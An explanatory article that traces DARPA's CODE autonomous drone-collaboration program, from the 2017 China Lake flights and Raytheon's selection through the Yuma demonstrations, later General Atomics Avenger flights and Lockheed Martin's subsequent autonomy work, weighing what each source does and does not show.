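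The tests also couldn't show how much CODE would reduce staffing, because the aircraft's usual crew of a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander remained responsible for safe flight. They worked alongside a test conductor, an operator for the White Force Network and the contractor's own operators.

Scheidt and colleagues argue that nobody can test autonomous software exhaustively. Its parts depend on one another, so testers cannot easily vary one condition at a time. An enemy can also study how the software behaves and invent a response that statistical testing would miss. Success in a planned scenario is therefore only limited evidence of how the software would perform in combat.

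### The flights at China Lake

The Phase 2 flights took place in April and May 2017 at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each had two major test events, and each wrote a plan with a detailed test method for every required ability. Both flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light, low-cost, single-engine unmanned aircraft with a rear propeller. The CODE software could control the aircraft's direction, altitude, speed and sensors.

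In an example scenario from Scheidt and colleagues, an aircraft follows programmed waypoints into a marked area and avoids obstacles. It may circle points of interest to gather information before leaving by another route. During the flight, a simulated jammer interferes with its communications or GPS.

DARPA's May 2017 budget document describes these flights as a check of "basic limited capability", with two real and four virtual Tigersharks.

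DARPA described the results in two ways in January 2018. Hoffman (2018) reproduces the text that accompanied the agency's video, which credits both teams with "numerous CODE capabilities" in flights with two real and four virtual aircraft. They included:

- navigating without GPS
- flying in formation and changing formation as the scenario required
- finding and engaging ground targets, using an aircraft's own sensors and help from teammates, with minimal supervision
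- adapting to the loss of friendly aircraft or the appearance of unexpected threats

DARPA was more cautious in its news release, saying that the flights validated the open architecture and the framework for testing. Ledé said the flights had exceeded their objectives "to stand up the infrastructure" and had shown "promising progress" toward future collaborative abilities.

Both accounts can be true, because each team may have shown every ability on the list at least once in a planned scenario while its software was still far from reliable in combat. Only two aircraft in a formation of six would have been real. "Engaging" a target almost certainly meant a simulated attack, since the test system was built around simulated weapons and no account mentions real ones.

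Scheidt and colleagues are more positive than Ledé, concluding that Phase 2 demonstrated the abilities aircraft would need to operate effectively without communications or GPS. But their paper is mainly about the test system and gives no results for the CODE software that would support such a strong conclusion. Ledé's account is probably more reliable, because he had good reason to present his own program well and still described its collaborative abilities as still to come.

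None of these accounts gives the number of test runs, the success rate or how often a person had to step in. They also don't separate the two teams' results. Lockheed Martin's software may have been better than Raytheon's at some tasks and worse at others.

### Why DARPA chose Raytheon

*The Week in Technology, Jan. 15-19, 2018* (Warwick, 2018) reported that DARPA chose Raytheon "over Lockheed Martin". An obvious explanation is that Lockheed Martin's system was worse.

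Some indirect evidence supports this. Scheidt and colleagues write that the flight data provided "insight on the relative performance of the two competing CODE designs", so DARPA had a basis for comparing them, and it would be odd if the agency had ignored it.

DARPA would let only one team carry out Phase 3, so at least one company had to leave even if both did well. The agency may also have compared the companies' prices, their plans for Phase 3 or the rights they offered the government over the software. Those rights could have mattered a great deal, because DARPA wanted to pass CODE on to the armed services and later described it as government-owned.

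DARPA's announcement included no ranking and no reason for choosing Raytheon, and Lockheed Martin has made no known public comment on the decision. The claim that Lockheed Martin's system was worse is therefore unsupported, though it could be true.

The value of Raytheon's Phase 3 award is also unknown. DARPA's *PE 0603286E* (2018) lists $30.1 million for CODE in fiscal 2018 and a request for $8.0 million in fiscal 2019, but these sums cover the whole program. Some of the money probably went to testing and other companies, so Raytheon's award was probably smaller than the $38.1 million total.

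### Raytheon's tests at Yuma

Phase 3 was much more ambitious than the China Lake flights. DARPA planned for the aircraft to attack and jam as a team, search with cameras and radio receivers, and assess the damage after a strike. One commander would add objectives, change flight restrictions and authorize attacks on simulated targets.

| Test | Software | Real aircraft | Virtual aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
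| China Lake, April–May 2017 | Lockheed Martin's and Raytheon's, tested separately | 2 | 4 |
| Yuma, reported November 2018 | Raytheon's, with some algorithms from outside suppliers | Up to 6 | Up to 24 |
| Yuma, February 2019 | Raytheon's | 6 | Up to 14 |

The tests reported in November 2018 lasted three weeks. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft received their objectives from a human commander and then faced a simulated air defense system. They operated without communications and GPS "for extended periods", and they searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared without warning.

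In the final demonstration in February 2019, the test team carried out four runs with virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives even when communications and GPS were unavailable. It gave no success rate for individual tasks.

Sources differ on how many virtual aircraft were in that demonstration. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program’s Success* gives 24, while DARPA gives a maximum of 14. APL ran the simulation and should have known the number, but it may have repeated the figure from the earlier tests.

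The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. The team scaled the simulated threats to match, which made the test fairer but didn't show that the software would work on a faster aircraft.

These results are weak evidence about whether DARPA chose the better team. By February 2019, Raytheon had had almost two years since the China Lake flights to improve its software. Lockheed Martin's version might have improved just as much with the same time and money. A fair comparison would use results from 2017, when both teams flew the same type of aircraft at the same site.

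DARPA had planned to end CODE in spring 2019, and APL reported that the software was moving to the Naval Air Systems Command. According to DARPA, the Navy had already built a repository of algorithms "tested throughout the development process". Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the Navy's aircraft development center, said the Navy would give other parts of the military the software and a secure environment for developing it.

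DARPA did not say whose work the repository contained. It could include algorithms that Lockheed Martin tested in Phase 2, but the software in the final demonstration came from Raytheon.

### CODE and Lockheed Martin's infrared sensor

General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which makes the Predator family of unmanned aircraft, later put CODE on a much faster aircraft, its jet-powered Avenger. It first flew this combination on 28 October 2020, as part of work on air-to-air targeting, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demos Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020). *DARPA CODE Autonomy Engine Demonstrated on Avenger UAS* (Ball, 2020) reports that the software steered the aircraft for more than two hours without pilot input. This is good evidence that engineers could move CODE to a very different aircraft, but weaker evidence of collaboration, because the reports describe only one Avenger.

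Two flights in 2022 combined CODE with Lockheed Martin's TacIRST, an infrared sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat and sends out no signal that could reveal its own position. In both flights, General Atomics used a government-supplied CODE engine and the Open Mission Systems standard to connect the sensor to the software flying the aircraft.

On 12 September, an AI agent flew an Avenger for nearly 30 minutes. General Atomics had developed the agent with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. According to General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022), the agent used live data from the Lockheed Martin sensors to change its route and avoid adversaries.

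General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Autonomous Collaboration Using Avenger UAS* (2022) describes the second flight, on 17 November, in which an Avenger flew with two crewed F-5 fighters and a Sabreliner business jet. Lockheed Martin operated the Sabreliner as a stand-in for a fighter. All four aircraft carried TacIRST, and the Avenger and the Sabreliner shared what their sensors detected. Five virtual Avengers also took part.

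Lockheed Martin contributed the sensor to these flights and, in November, the Sabreliner. The CODE engine probably descended from Raytheon's Phase 3 software, since that was the version DARPA completed before handing CODE over to the Navy. The flights are therefore not evidence that anyone was still using Lockheed Martin's own CODE software.

### Lockheed Martin's later autonomy work

Lockheed Martin has continued to develop its own software for directing unmanned aircraft. Montalbano's *Lockheed demos AI battle management system that can improvise* (December 2025) reports a test in which the company simulated a fuel problem on a Stalker drone. The software offered the operator several new plans, and the operator chose one that gave the Stalker's tasks to another drone. In January, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that its MDCX system had commanded a Stalker and a small quadcopter at the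 same time in the United Kingdom. The company also works on AI for single aircraft. Its *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16. Like CODE, MDCX directs several aircraft from one system and uses Open Mission Systems, but other companies use that standard too. No known source traces MDCX to CODE. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin’s Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* (2026), which draws on interviews with company representatives, traces Lockheed Martin's unmanned aircraft back to the 1960s without mentioning CODE.
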